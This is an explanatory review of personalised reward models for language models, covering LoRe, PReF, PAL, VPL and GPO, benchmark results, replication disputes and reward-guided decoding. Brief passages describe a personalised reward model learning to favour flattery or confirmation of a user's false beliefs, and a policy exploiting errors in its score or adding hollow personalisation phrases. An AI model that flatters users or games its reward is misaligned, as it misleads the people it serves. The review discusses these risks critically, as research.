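The first choice implies 2w − (1 − w) > 0, so w > 0.33. The second narrows the range to 0.33–0.75, and the third to 0.50–0.75. The user seems to care somewhat more about concision than warmth.

This reasoning assumes that the user never chooses against their own taste. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for such choices, and its best estimate is w = 0.66. But the evidence for this value is weak, because a user with w = 0.66 would make these three choices 25% of the time, compared with 17% for a user who cared only about concision (w = 1). If the user had picked the other answer in the third pair, the estimate would have been 0.34, and warmth would have counted for more than concision.

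If one answer is both more concise and warmer than the other, every value of w predicts the same choice, so the user's choice reveals very little about w. PReF therefore calculates which combination of weights is most uncertain after the user's earlier choices, then has a language model write two answers whose base rewards differ in that combination. Ten choices between pairs selected this way can reveal much more about w than ten choices from an ordinary chat history.

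### Tastes that the weights cannot express

More choices reduce the effect of slips, but they don't help if the base rewards don't capture the user's taste. Suppose the user wants replies that affirm their faith. If a religious and a secular reply are equally concise and warm, they get the same score whatever w is, and the reward model can't separate them however many choices the user makes. If the religious replies in the user's history were also warmer, the fit will raise the weight on warmth instead. The user will then get warmer replies about recipes and tax returns, though they never asked for warmth.

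Base rewards can reflect only the disagreements that appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of answers drawn from current language models often contain none that reflects traditional values. A reward model trained on choices among such answers may never learn a base reward for those values.

LoRe also doesn't allow negative weights. It can ignore a base reward for warmth, but it can't represent a user's dislike of warm answers unless another base reward favours cold ones. PReF avoids this problem by allowing negative weights. In both methods, though, a user's weights are the same for every prompt. Someone who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about philosophy needs base rewards that treat the two topics differently, and each extra base reward adds a weight to estimate from the user's few choices.

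### Prototypes and latent vectors

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed. Answers are points in a space, and each person has an ideal point somewhere in that space. Of two answers, the person prefers the one closer to their ideal point. With the sign arranged so that higher is better, the score is

r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖², where a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

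The function f is a small neural network that learns which differences between answers matter to people. PAL learns the prototypes p₁ to p_K from the whole population. A user's ideal point a is a mixture of these prototypes, with weights that add up to 1, so PAL only has to learn K weights for a new user. With two prototypes, every modelled ideal point lies on the line between them, so PAL can only approximate a user whose true ideal point is far from that line. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point changes with the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the weighted sum.

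*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which adapts to a new user without fitting any weights. An encoder network takes the user's preference pairs and outputs a latent vector z, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network takes z, the prompt x and the answer y, and outputs the score r(x, y, z).

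The encoder gives a bell curve for each number in z, and the curve is wide when the pairs contain little information about the user. Training maximises the average of

log P(user's choice | z) − KL[q(z | user's pairs) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is high when the model predicts the user's choices well. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's curve q moves away from p, a standard curve shared by all users. The penalty limits how much the encoder can infer from a few choices. If it is too strong, all users get nearly the same z and the model is global again. Ryan and colleagues' version of VPL drew z at random from q during training and used the centre of q during evaluation, so that a user's scores would not vary between runs.

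Group preference optimisation (GPO) goes further in this direction and has no separate user vector. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extra transformer module that takes a user's example pairs, in numerical form, together with the new pair. The module is trained on many small tasks, each of which is to predict one user's preferences from that user's examples. Like VPL, it needs no further training for a new user.

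### What the developers' own tests found

The table compares each method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a global reward model in tests by the method's developers. For PAL, the global model is the version with one prototype.

| Test | Global | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| VPL, two simulated users | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| VPL, four simulated users | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| PAL, people judging summaries | 59.3 | 59.7 |
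| LoRe, PersonalLLM, new simulated users | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| LoRe, people judging summaries, new users | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| LoRe, PRISM, new users | 61.0 | 71.0 |

Poddar and colleagues simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated on several qualities. In the test with two users, one always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two agree, so a global model necessarily scores about 50%. VPL only has to identify the user, and a single choice could in principle be enough for that. With four users, who agree on some pairs, VPL's gain fell from 25 points to 8.

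VPL tolerated some errors in a user's answers. It still beat the global model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the answers at test time, and it did about as well as the global model when they reversed half, which removes all information about the user.

PAL also did best when researchers had built the differences between users into the data. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images and simulated two groups of users who preferred different filters. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a global model. On real judgements of summaries, using five prototypes instead of one added only 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues say such gains are small because companies that collect preferences often give annotators strict grading rules, which hide differences in taste. In one large image dataset, annotators who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. In simulations,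 Chen and colleagues also found that modelling several kinds of user lowers accuracy when there are too few choices per user.

LoRe has the strongest results with real people. It was tested on TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and it fitted each new worker's weights to 50 of their choices. With 100 choices per worker in the training data, LoRe's accuracy on new workers was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for the global model, a single model for all users. With 150 choices per worker, LoRe reached 66.7% and the global model 64.3%. LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points, which suggests that much of the original lead came from learning shared tastes better from little data.

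The PRISM result is harder to explain. New users supplied about four choices each, and in the worked example, three choices gave little information about even a single weight. LoRe still beat the global model by 10 points, while VPL and PAL scored 2 to 3 points below it. Bose and colleagues attribute LoRe's success to its small number of parameters per user. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

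Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF needs five choices from a new simulated user to beat a standard reward model, and 10 to 20 selected questions to determine a user's weights. In a test with real people, PReF used about ten responses from each person to steer GPT-4o's answers towards that person's estimated taste, and people preferred the results to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. Part of this margin could come from changes that most people would like.

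### Users made from reward models

LoRe's highest accuracy was on PersonalLLM, which many later methods also use. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight answers each from leading chatbots of the time. They had ten open reward models score every answer and defined a simulated user as a mixture of those models:

r(x, y, u) = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + w₂ · RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

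The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that add up to 1. A very small value of its parameter α puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, while a large value gives all users similar weights.

The simulated users disagree with each other. A majority of them preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 1,000 written personas, a majority of the personas preferred the same answer on nearly 90%. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the simulated users closely resemble people. They compare the dataset to ImageNet, an artificial image-recognition test that still led to better methods for real images.

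There is good reason to doubt that success on PersonalLLM carries over to people, because its simulated users follow the same formula that LoRe and PReF use. Success therefore shows that these methods can recover a structure built into the simulation, but not how well they handle tastes with a different structure.

The new users in the table's LoRe test were also much like the training users. α was 0.001, which makes nearly every user a copy of one of the ten reward models. The 1,000 training users and the 1,000 new users therefore each included about 100 copies of every model. LoRe had to work out from nine choices which of the ten a new user matched.

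Simulated users never choose by mistake, and their choices in this test were easy because each pair contained the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Reward models presumably agree on many such pairs, since a global model reached 86%. The ten reward models also probably share some biases, as the reward models studied by Christian and colleagues did. No mixture of the ten with positive weights can produce a user who prefers an answer that all ten score lower.

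### Newer methods and conflicting results

Several methods combine or refine these designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses an encoder like VPL's to estimate a distribution for the new user, then derives weights on base rewards from that distribution. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps VPL's latent vector but gives it more influence when the user's choices provide a stronger signal.

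Meta reward modelling (MRM), from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), aims to learn starting values from which a few preference pairs are enough to fit the model well to almost any user. In the researchers' own test, it beat all the other methods, especially when users supplied very few examples.

*One Adapts to Any* and the LoRe paper by Bose and colleagues report conflicting results for the older methods. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe improved steadily with more choices, while VPL hardly improved. In *One Adapts to Any*, VPL and GPO did better than LoRe at every number of examples, and LoRe improved noticeably only with larger numbers. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model outperformed VPL, PAL and GPO.

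Adapting to a user can make a reward model less accurate. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested mixture models, which combine several specialised "experts", using 50 choices from each of five simulated PersonalLLM users. The study's model improved the most, but two rival mixture models lost accuracy after adapting. A single reward model already averaged 92.4% on these users, so there was little room to improve.

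Nearly all the developers in these studies found that their own method was best, and most of the tests used simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), which proposes further training at the time of use, still relies on simulated users from PersonalLLM and the two UltraFeedback datasets in the VPL study.

### A comparison across levels of disagreement

Dong and colleagues ran a comparison without proposing a method of their own. They chose three datasets in which users disagree to different degrees.

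P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset whose users have opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style. On 98% of the pairs, at least 30% of the users disagree with the majority. The PersonalLLM version has eight users, each of which is a single reward model, and that much disagreement occurs on 16% of the pairs. For TL;DR, the researchers used the five workers who had judged the most summaries. That much disagreement occurred on 27% of the pairs, but the majority opinion still matched each worker's choices 81 to 87% of the time.

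The most a reward model can gain from personalisation is the gap between how consistent a user is and how often majority opinion matches that user. Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent, which limits the gain on TL;DR to 3 to 9 points. On P-SOUPS, the simulated users are perfectly consistent and majority opinion matches a user only 51 to 59% of the time, so the possible gain is over 40 points.

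Four of the eight methods were VPL, GPO, an existing reward model with no further training, and a global model trained on everyone's choices. An individual model used only one user's choices. A conditional model received the user's ID number in the prompt. A retrieval method gave a language model the user's three most relevant past choices. Li and colleagues published the last method in 2024, and Dong and colleagues call it the personalised RM. It learns a vector for each user. Its loss is a weighted average of the loss with the user's vector and the loss with a generic vector, so it learns individual and shared tastes together.

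The table shows average accuracy in per cent with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, no further training | 51 | 62 | 65 |
| Global model | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Conditional model | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Retrieval | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| VPL | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| GPO | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| Individual models | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| Personalised RM | 86 | 88 | 68 |

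The personalised reward model beat the global model by 37 points where users strongly disagree. On real people's judgements, it beat the global model by 4 points and a reward model with no training on these data by only 3.

Sharing parameters between users helped only when there was enough data. With 1,000 training samples from P-SOUPS, the individual models reached 74% and the personalised reward model 55%. With 10,000 samples, the personalised reward model reached 83% and the individual models 79%.

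On PersonalLLM, VPL's accuracy for each of the eight users was identical to the global model's to two decimal places. Unless this is a copying error, VPL had learned not to use its latent vector, which can happen when the penalty in its training is too strong.

The average also doesn't show how well the methods work for unusual users. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The global model and VPL predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, worse than guessing. The personalised RM reached 57%, the individual model 71% and GPO 81%. But GPO was less reliable for other users and fell below 50% for two of them.

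GPO did best with new PersonalLLM users, reaching 83% accuracy with 30 preference pairs and 85% with 100, equal to individual models trained on the full dataset. The global model scored 74%, and two simple alternatives did about the same. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73 to 75%, and training the global model further on the new user's pairs gave 71 to 73%. These new users were also simulated, and GPO scored 59% on TL;DR, which is a reason not to expect the same accuracy with real people.

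### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether fitting a reward model to users damages its general abilities. They started from an existing model that was good at safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench before and after.

| | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 | 96 |
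| P-SOUPS, global | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| PersonalLLM, global | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| PersonalLLM, individual | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| TL;DR, global | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| TL;DR, individual | 93 | 84 | 97 |

They call the loss a "personalization tax" and report that it is up to 20% on safety and reasoning. But on P-SOUPS, the individual models lost 20 points in ordinary chat, 10 in safety and 7 in reasoning. On TL;DR they lost nothing.

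The global model lost more than the individual models on all three datasets, so personalisation can't be the main cause of the damage. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of preferences seems to overwrite some of what the model had already learned, especially when the pooled labels contradict each other. The global P-SOUPS model was trained on labels that were close to random, and it lost 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning. The conditional model, which also hadn't learned the users' preferences, did about as badly on that dataset, with 70% in safety and 54% in reasoning.

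This test measures only accidental damage, because none of the datasets was built around users who want dangerous instructions or false reassurance. The results don't show how a reward model would score responses after learning from such a user's choices.

### Whether a reward model should follow every preference

Even a reward model with no accidental damage could fit a user too well. If a user always picks answers that flatter them or confirm a false belief, a personalised reward model learns to score such answers higher. Dong and colleagues warn that personalised systems could create filter bubbles, reinforce biases and increase polarisation. On this view, a user's choices should affect tone, length and perhaps stance on contested questions, but not whether an answer is true or safe. The argument is strongest when the harm falls on other people, because a user's preferences don't justify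 helping them hurt someone else.

The main reply is that a global reward model isn't neutral either. Poddar and colleagues object that a small group of AI researchers chooses the values behind current training, and that pooled preferences can override a minority with a lot at stake, as in the Pell Grant example. The PersonalLLM user for whom the global model did worse than guessing is a small example of this. A rule against following unusual preferences would protect some users from bad answers but deny others good answers that are unpopular.

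A developer can let a reward model follow some of a user's preferences and not others. LoRe's weights add up to 1 and can't be negative, so if all the base rewards rank two responses the same way, that ranking holds for every user. For example, if each base reward scores a refusal above instructions for making a weapon, no user's choices can reverse the order. PReF allows negative weights, so it lacks this protection. LoRe's restriction prevents it from serving a user who dislikes warmth, but it could also serve as a safeguard if the developer checks the base rewards. The check is necessary because their training doesn't guarantee that they rank dangerous answers the same way.

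This safeguard works only for cases that the developer can identify in advance. It is much harder to apply to flattery or one-sided political answers, because a base reward that penalised them for everyone would also overrule users with a legitimate reason to want encouragement or a committed point of view. For unclear cases, Poddar and colleagues suggest using VPL's estimate of how uncertain it is about a user's preferences. A chatbot could decline to answer when more questions fail to reduce that uncertainty. They have not tested this, and it would not stop a user whose harmful preference is clear.

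## Whether a better personal score produces better personal answers

Most of the accuracy figures above come from ranking existing answers. But a user wants a new answer, so a better personal score helps only if it changes what the chatbot writes or which of several drafts it shows.

Reward-guided decoding is a third way to use the score, besides reinforcement learning and Best-of-N. It applies the score while the policy is still generating an answer. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that only this method is practical for large numbers of users. They say training a policy for every user costs too much, and Best-of-N is too slow because the policy has to generate N answers before the user sees one. They test whether personalised reward models that rank answers well also help to generate them.

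### Choosing the next token

A policy writes by giving every possible next token a probability. Reward-guided decoding takes the most probable tokens, adds each of them in turn to the unfinished answer, and scores the result with the reward model. It then writes the token v with the highest value of

log π(v | x, y) + w · r(x, y + v, u)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer so far, u is the user and π is the probability from the policy. The developer sets the weight w, which determines how far the reward can override the policy's word probabilities.

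Suppose a user who wants a reply that affirms their faith writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and the answer so far is "You might find comfort in". The numbers in the table are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Log probability | Reward | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "talking" | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| "friends" | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −1.00 |
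| "prayer" | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1.8 | −1.20 | 0.60 |

The chatbot writes "talking" if w is 1 and "prayer" if w is 2, with the switch at about 1.44. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling w, but it would leave the reward model's pairwise accuracy unchanged. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore have very different effects on the same chatbot. Rezk and colleagues found that even reward models trained by the same method can give scores of different sizes, so they searched for a suitable weight for each model.

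A deeper problem is that an ordinary reward model learns from complete answers but has to score fragments during decoding. If a user likes short replies, the model should score a draft that will end after two sentences above one that will run to six paragraphs, but after ten tokens both drafts are the same length. The model has to predict how much the user will like the finished answer. Training on pairs of complete answers doesn't train it to do this, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether it can.

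Some methods train a model to score unfinished text. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains a reward model to predict the final score at every point in the text. *PAD* (2024) uses a personalised reward model to derive a function that estimates the value of each possible next token. Rezk and colleagues included a method of this kind, GenARM, in their comparison, but they used a global version that had no information about the user.

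### Two more ways to measure success

The reward model's accuracy doesn't account for the policy, which supplies the first term of the formula. Rezk and colleagues therefore define policy accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which the decoder's combined score is higher for the chosen answer. Removing the reward term gives the share in which the policy alone favours the chosen answer, after an adjustment for length.

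Policy accuracy still concerns answers that someone else wrote. To evaluate new text, Rezk and colleagues define behavioural alignment as the average similarity between what the chatbot writes and what the user wrote for the same prompt. Their main measure of similarity is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If a researcher called a paper "Learning to rank with few labels" and the chatbot proposes "Ranking with few labels", the three matching words make up three quarters of the chatbot's title and half of the researcher's. ROUGE-1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which is 0.60, or 60 on the scale that Rezk and colleagues use.

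The comparison covers VPL, PAL, LoRe, PReF and MPU, a simple baseline that gives each user a small network. All the reward models have at most 0.5 billion parameters.

### Ranking results on summaries and on PRISM

For the TL;DR summaries, Rezk and colleagues adapted the reward models to 31 new workers, using 100 choices from each. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Policy accuracy is for the largest policy, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

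| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 55.1 |
| Global | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 62.6 |
| Policy alone | – | 64.6 |

PAL had the most accurate reward model, at 87.0%, but it doesn't support this kind of decoding. Across the other methods, Kendall's tau between the two accuracies was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. A tau of 0.08 means the two rankings put 54% of pairs in the same order, so choosing between two methods by their reward accuracy would have been little better than chance. But eight methods are too few to establish how weak the link is in general.

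Personal rewards can work in the decoder's formula. With LoRe, the combined score was 16 points more accurate than the policy's own probabilities, but with every other method it was less accurate. Giving the reward a weight of zero would have avoided that loss. Rezk and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best policy accuracy for the workers in the training data, so either their search did not try values close to zero or the best weight for those workers did not suit new workers.

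On PRISM, no personalised reward model matched the global one. The main comparison used only one test choice from each of 139 new participants, because computing policy accuracy takes a lot of computation. The global reward model reached 77.9% and the best personalised one, PReF, reached 74.3%, a difference of about five participants. On the full test split, the global model's lead was smaller, at 64.5% to 62.7%. Both scores were much lower than on the subset, which suggests that the subset was unusually easy.

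The methods ranked differently on policy accuracy on the subset. VPL's reward accuracy was almost 10 points below the global model's, but its policy accuracy was slightly higher than the global model's with the two smaller policies and slightly lower with the two larger ones. PReF's policy accuracy fell to 57–59%.

These results also bear on the most surprising claim in the earlier tests, LoRe's 10-point lead over a global model on PRISM from about four choices per user. Rezk and colleagues measured 56.5% for LoRe and 60.3% for a version that alternates between updating the base rewards and the users' weights. They say that LoRe's published code does not reproduce the original gain because of a fault in its data preparation. Their own versions are not exact copies. The alternating version originally built on an existing Skywork reward model, but they trained a much smaller model from scratch,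 which might partly explain the low scores. Still, until someone reproduces LoRe's original result, it is weak evidence that four choices are enough.

Rezk and colleagues also changed PReF to score one answer at a time, as decoding requires, whereas the original scored two complete answers together. The data differed even more. PReF needs many users to judge the same answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model simulate 50 users' preferences for each PRISM prompt. Rezk and colleagues used the real choices of PRISM's participants, who rarely judged the same answers. PReF's poor results on PRISM may therefore reflect a shortage of suitable data more than a fault in the method.

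### Writing titles as their authors would

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to measure behavioural alignment, using researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their own papers. For each abstract, the chosen answer is the author's real title, and the rejected answer is the real title of another author's paper on a similar subject. The team had first used titles written by a language model as rejected answers, but simple classifiers could recognise them by their style. The test covers 126 new authors with about 49 preference pairs each.

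The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the title it guided above the policy's unguided title.

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 | 73.7 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.8 | 55.5 |
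| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 45.2 | 99.8 |
| LoRe, alternating | 85.0 | 66.5 | 41.1 | 96.3 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| No adaptation | – | – | 45.5 | – |

The global reward model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in accuracy but produced titles equally close to the authors' own. Neither reward accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted which method would write the best titles. Across all methods and policy sizes, Kendall's tau with ROUGE-1 was between −0.15 and −0.11 for reward accuracy and between −0.16 and −0.02 for policy accuracy.

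The win rates were no more useful, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.03. This evaluation is circular because the same reward model first guides the writing and then judges the result. GenARM scored its own titles higher in 99.8% of cases, although they were slightly further from the authors' titles than those written with no adaptation. Such a win rate shows that decoding raised the score, as designed, but not whether the score was right. According to Rezk and colleagues, earlier studies of guided decoding relied on this kind of test.

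Circularity is especially worrying for personalised rewards, because a policy can exploit any error in a score, and a score learned from a few choices probably has more errors. *One Adapts to Any* warns of this risk. In Pref-LaMP, however, two global models had the highest self-judged win rates, so the problem isn't specific to personalisation.

### What the titles can and cannot show

The way Pref-LaMP forms its pairs may explain much of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the writing it guides. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a reward model can pick the right one by matching titles to the abstract, without any information about the author. The global model probably reaches 85% accuracy this way. Matching helps little in decoding, because a policy given an abstract seldom writes a title for some other paper. Pairing two titles for the same paper,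 such as a plain one and one with a pun, would better test whether a model captures the author's taste.

ROUGE-1 has a related weakness. The policy scored 45.5 without any information about the author, because a paper's subject determines many of the words in its title. The author's taste can affect only some of the remaining words, and even someone who knows the author well couldn't predict all of those. This makes half-point differences between methods hard to interpret.

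At every policy size, the scores for the global model, LoRe and a variant of MPU were also within 0.05 points of each other. Three reward models that each changed the wording in their own way would be unlikely to get such similar scores, so they may have produced nearly the same titles. This would happen if the weight w was very small. For Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues chose the weight partly by ROUGE-1 and fluency, which both tend to be higher for the policy's own wording. A small weight doesn't explain everything, since the global model still scored its guided titles above the unguided ones almost every time. But if the rewards had little influence, the near-identical results would be weak evidence of what a more influential reward could do.

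Pref-LaMP measures how well a chatbot imitates an author. Imitation is the right goal for a tool that drafts text in someone's name. The score is a less direct guide to the answers people want to read, which may be quite unlike anything they would write themselves.

### Examples in the prompt as a rival

In-context learning needs no reward model. The developer puts some of the author's earlier abstracts and titles in the prompt, and the policy writes a title for the new abstract. Rezk and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the examples: at random and by similarity to the new abstract. The table gives ROUGE-1 for policies of four sizes.

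| Policy size | No adaptation | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

Reward guidance worked better for the two smaller policies, and retrieved examples worked better for the two larger ones. Retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by 1.7 points at 3 billion parameters and by 2.9 at 7 billion. These margins are somewhat smaller than the 3 to 5 points given in the paper's summary. Using more examples improved the results further. Rezk and colleagues conclude that developers with policies of at least 3 billion parameters should use retrieved examples instead of personalised reward models.

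The advice is sound for text like these titles, and the trend with model size suggests that the advantage would persist in today's much larger chatbots. But the gain may not be entirely personal, because examples from similar papers show which technical terms an author uses as well as how the author phrases a title. Random examples, which reveal less about the subject, account for just over half of the 3.4-point improvement at 7 billion parameters. A test with another author's titles would show how much of the rest depends on the author.

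A policy can also write several drafts with examples in its prompt, and a reward model can then choose among them. Rezk and colleagues compare examples with rewards but don't test this combination.

### Choosing among finished drafts

Best-of-N avoids the problem of unfinished text because the reward model scores only complete answers. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had Qwen2.5 7B write 64 drafts for each prompt, which already included information about the user. Their nine datasets cover news headlines, research paper titles, tweets, the three subject areas of LaMP-QA, and explanations of why a product or place on Amazon, Yelp or Google suits someone.

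They first measured how much a perfect choice of draft could achieve. For each prompt, they found the draft with the highest ROUGE-L score against a reference text for that user. ROUGE-L is related to ROUGE-1 but counts words in matching order. The difference between this draft's score and a random draft's score is the possible improvement. Four existing reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which also received the user's information, achieved at most 23% of it, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On LaMP-QA, the models did no better than a random draft.

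Much better selection is possible. Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained a small network of about 3 million parameters to predict each draft's ROUGE-L from Qwen's internal representations of the prompt, the user's information and the draft. The network beat all four reward models on every dataset. They also fine-tuned one of the existing reward models for the same task, and it achieved between 22 and 70% of the possible improvement. The small network also came out ahead on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, which was not used in its training.

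These results qualify the pessimism of Rezk and colleagues. A better score led to better text when the reward model ranked finished drafts and had been trained on similar ones. The study behind these results also used its small network to guide decoding, intervening only when Qwen was uncertain about the next token. Overall, this achieved only a small part of the improvement possible through selection. On seven of the nine datasets, the guided text was better than a single draft but worse than the best of four. It was better than the best of 64 on tweets, but worse than a single draft on headlines.

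The improvement hardly depended on whose data the reward models used. On the recommendation data, Ma, Zhang and Zhao compared their network with VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe and GPO, all of which learned from up to eight of each user's earlier interactions. They then replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with another user's. The ROUGE-L scores of the drafts the reward models chose changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

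Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that every draft already reflected the user's information, so choosing among the drafts could add little personalisation. The reward models may also have learned what the reference texts have in common, such as their usual length and tone. Either way, a gain in the final text is not evidence of personalisation until someone repeats the test with another user's parameters.

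The figures for the room for improvement also need some caution. ROUGE-L and BLEU ranked the same draft first for only 12 to 37% of prompts, so the draft that scores best on one measure is often a lucky match. For the three LaMP-QA datasets, the reference texts came from Personalized RewardBench, where Gemini wrote them with the asker's rubric in its prompt. On these datasets, the test therefore measures closeness to Gemini's personalised answers, although the paper states that the users wrote the reference texts.

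The research titles come from the same source as Pref-LaMP, so the results can be loosely compared. With three retrieved examples and the best of 64 drafts, Ma, Zhang and Zhao reached a ROUGE-L of 39.6 on the 100-point scale. Rezk and colleagues reached 43.8 with eight retrieved examples and no selection, using a model of the same family and size. The test authors were different, and sampling 64 varied drafts makes each one less likely to match the real title, so the results don't establish which approach is better. They do suggest that a developer should improve the prompt before generating 64 drafts.

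Evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Personalized RewardBench reports that its scores predict results after PPO training better than earlier benchmarks do, but it tested only six reward models, none of them personalised. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from P-GenRM, their personalised reward model, but language models judged the new answers. Reward models often share preferences, and if these judges share P-GenRM's, the test is partly circular.

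### What people preferred

The best evidence that a personal score can improve answers for real people comes from a test by Shenfeld and colleagues. Volunteers preferred PReF's adapted answers to GPT-4o's own 67% of the time, but with only 28 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval is 57% to 77%. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights and the other 15 to test the result, and the volunteers did not know about this split.

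This directly tests the whole process, from a person making a few choices to the same person judging a new answer. But no group received answers adapted to someone else's weights, a control that looks essential given the swap test by Ma, Zhang and Zhao.

In a separate experiment with simulated PRISM users, Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the instructions that participants had written for their ideal chatbot. Answers that followed the instructions beat ordinary answers 62% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. Rezk and colleagues found the opposite for examples in the prompt, but a general instruction contains much less information than several examples of a person's work. A language model supplied both the simulated preferences and the final verdicts, which favours a method that learns to predict such preferences.

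Putting information about the user in the prompt does not reliably help either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) drew facts about 47 people from their real conversations with a chatbot. Three annotators picked out the facts relevant to each new request, and five language models then answered the request with and without these facts. In 54.6% of the ratings, the annotators considered the personalised answer no better than the generic one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the facts, while Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 did worse.

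The annotators were not the people in the conversations, so they had to guess what would suit someone else. Their ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33. Reward models trained on these ratings correlated with them at about 0.3. Zhang, Liu and August call this modest, but it is nearly as high as the correlation between annotators.

The study also found that all five language models used as judges rated personalised answers higher than people did. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas the annotators were indifferent to such phrases. A policy trained on scores from such a judge could learn to add these phrases without adapting the substance of its answers.

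*UXBench Pro*, published in October 2026, shows most clearly how a more accurate personal score can coexist with worse personal answers. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University developed it from the logs of a widely used AI assistant. They described each user by age group, region, education, stage of life, device price, amount of use, and feedback habits. They then tested their reward model on 800 real choices between two answers. It predicted 76.9% of the choices correctly without the user's profile and 81.9% with it. Most of the gain came from choices that depended on style, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%.

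Seven assistants then answered 1,000 requests with and without the user's profile. Even when given the profile, the same reward model preferred the personalised answer in less than half of comparisons (45.2%, up from 37.5% without the profile). Users did not judge these answers themselves, although the reward model's preferences had matched real choices fairly well.

Results varied widely around the average. The reward model preferred personalised answers for about 62% of requests from people who often gave feedback of both kinds or were mostly critical, but for under 40% of requests from those who rarely or never gave feedback. Most assistants wrote shorter answers when they had the profile, and those that shortened their answers the most lost the most comparisons. GPT-5.5, which did not systematically shorten its answers, was the only assistant to benefit from the profile across all five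 feedback habits.

A personalised reward model could help with this problem by choosing between a personalised and a generic draft for each request. *UXBench Pro* did not test this, because it used its reward model only to evaluate answers. Its results suggest that the choice would matter most when a request follows earlier conversation. Personalised answers won about half the time without earlier conversation but only 41% of the time with it, perhaps because the conversation already showed what the user wanted.
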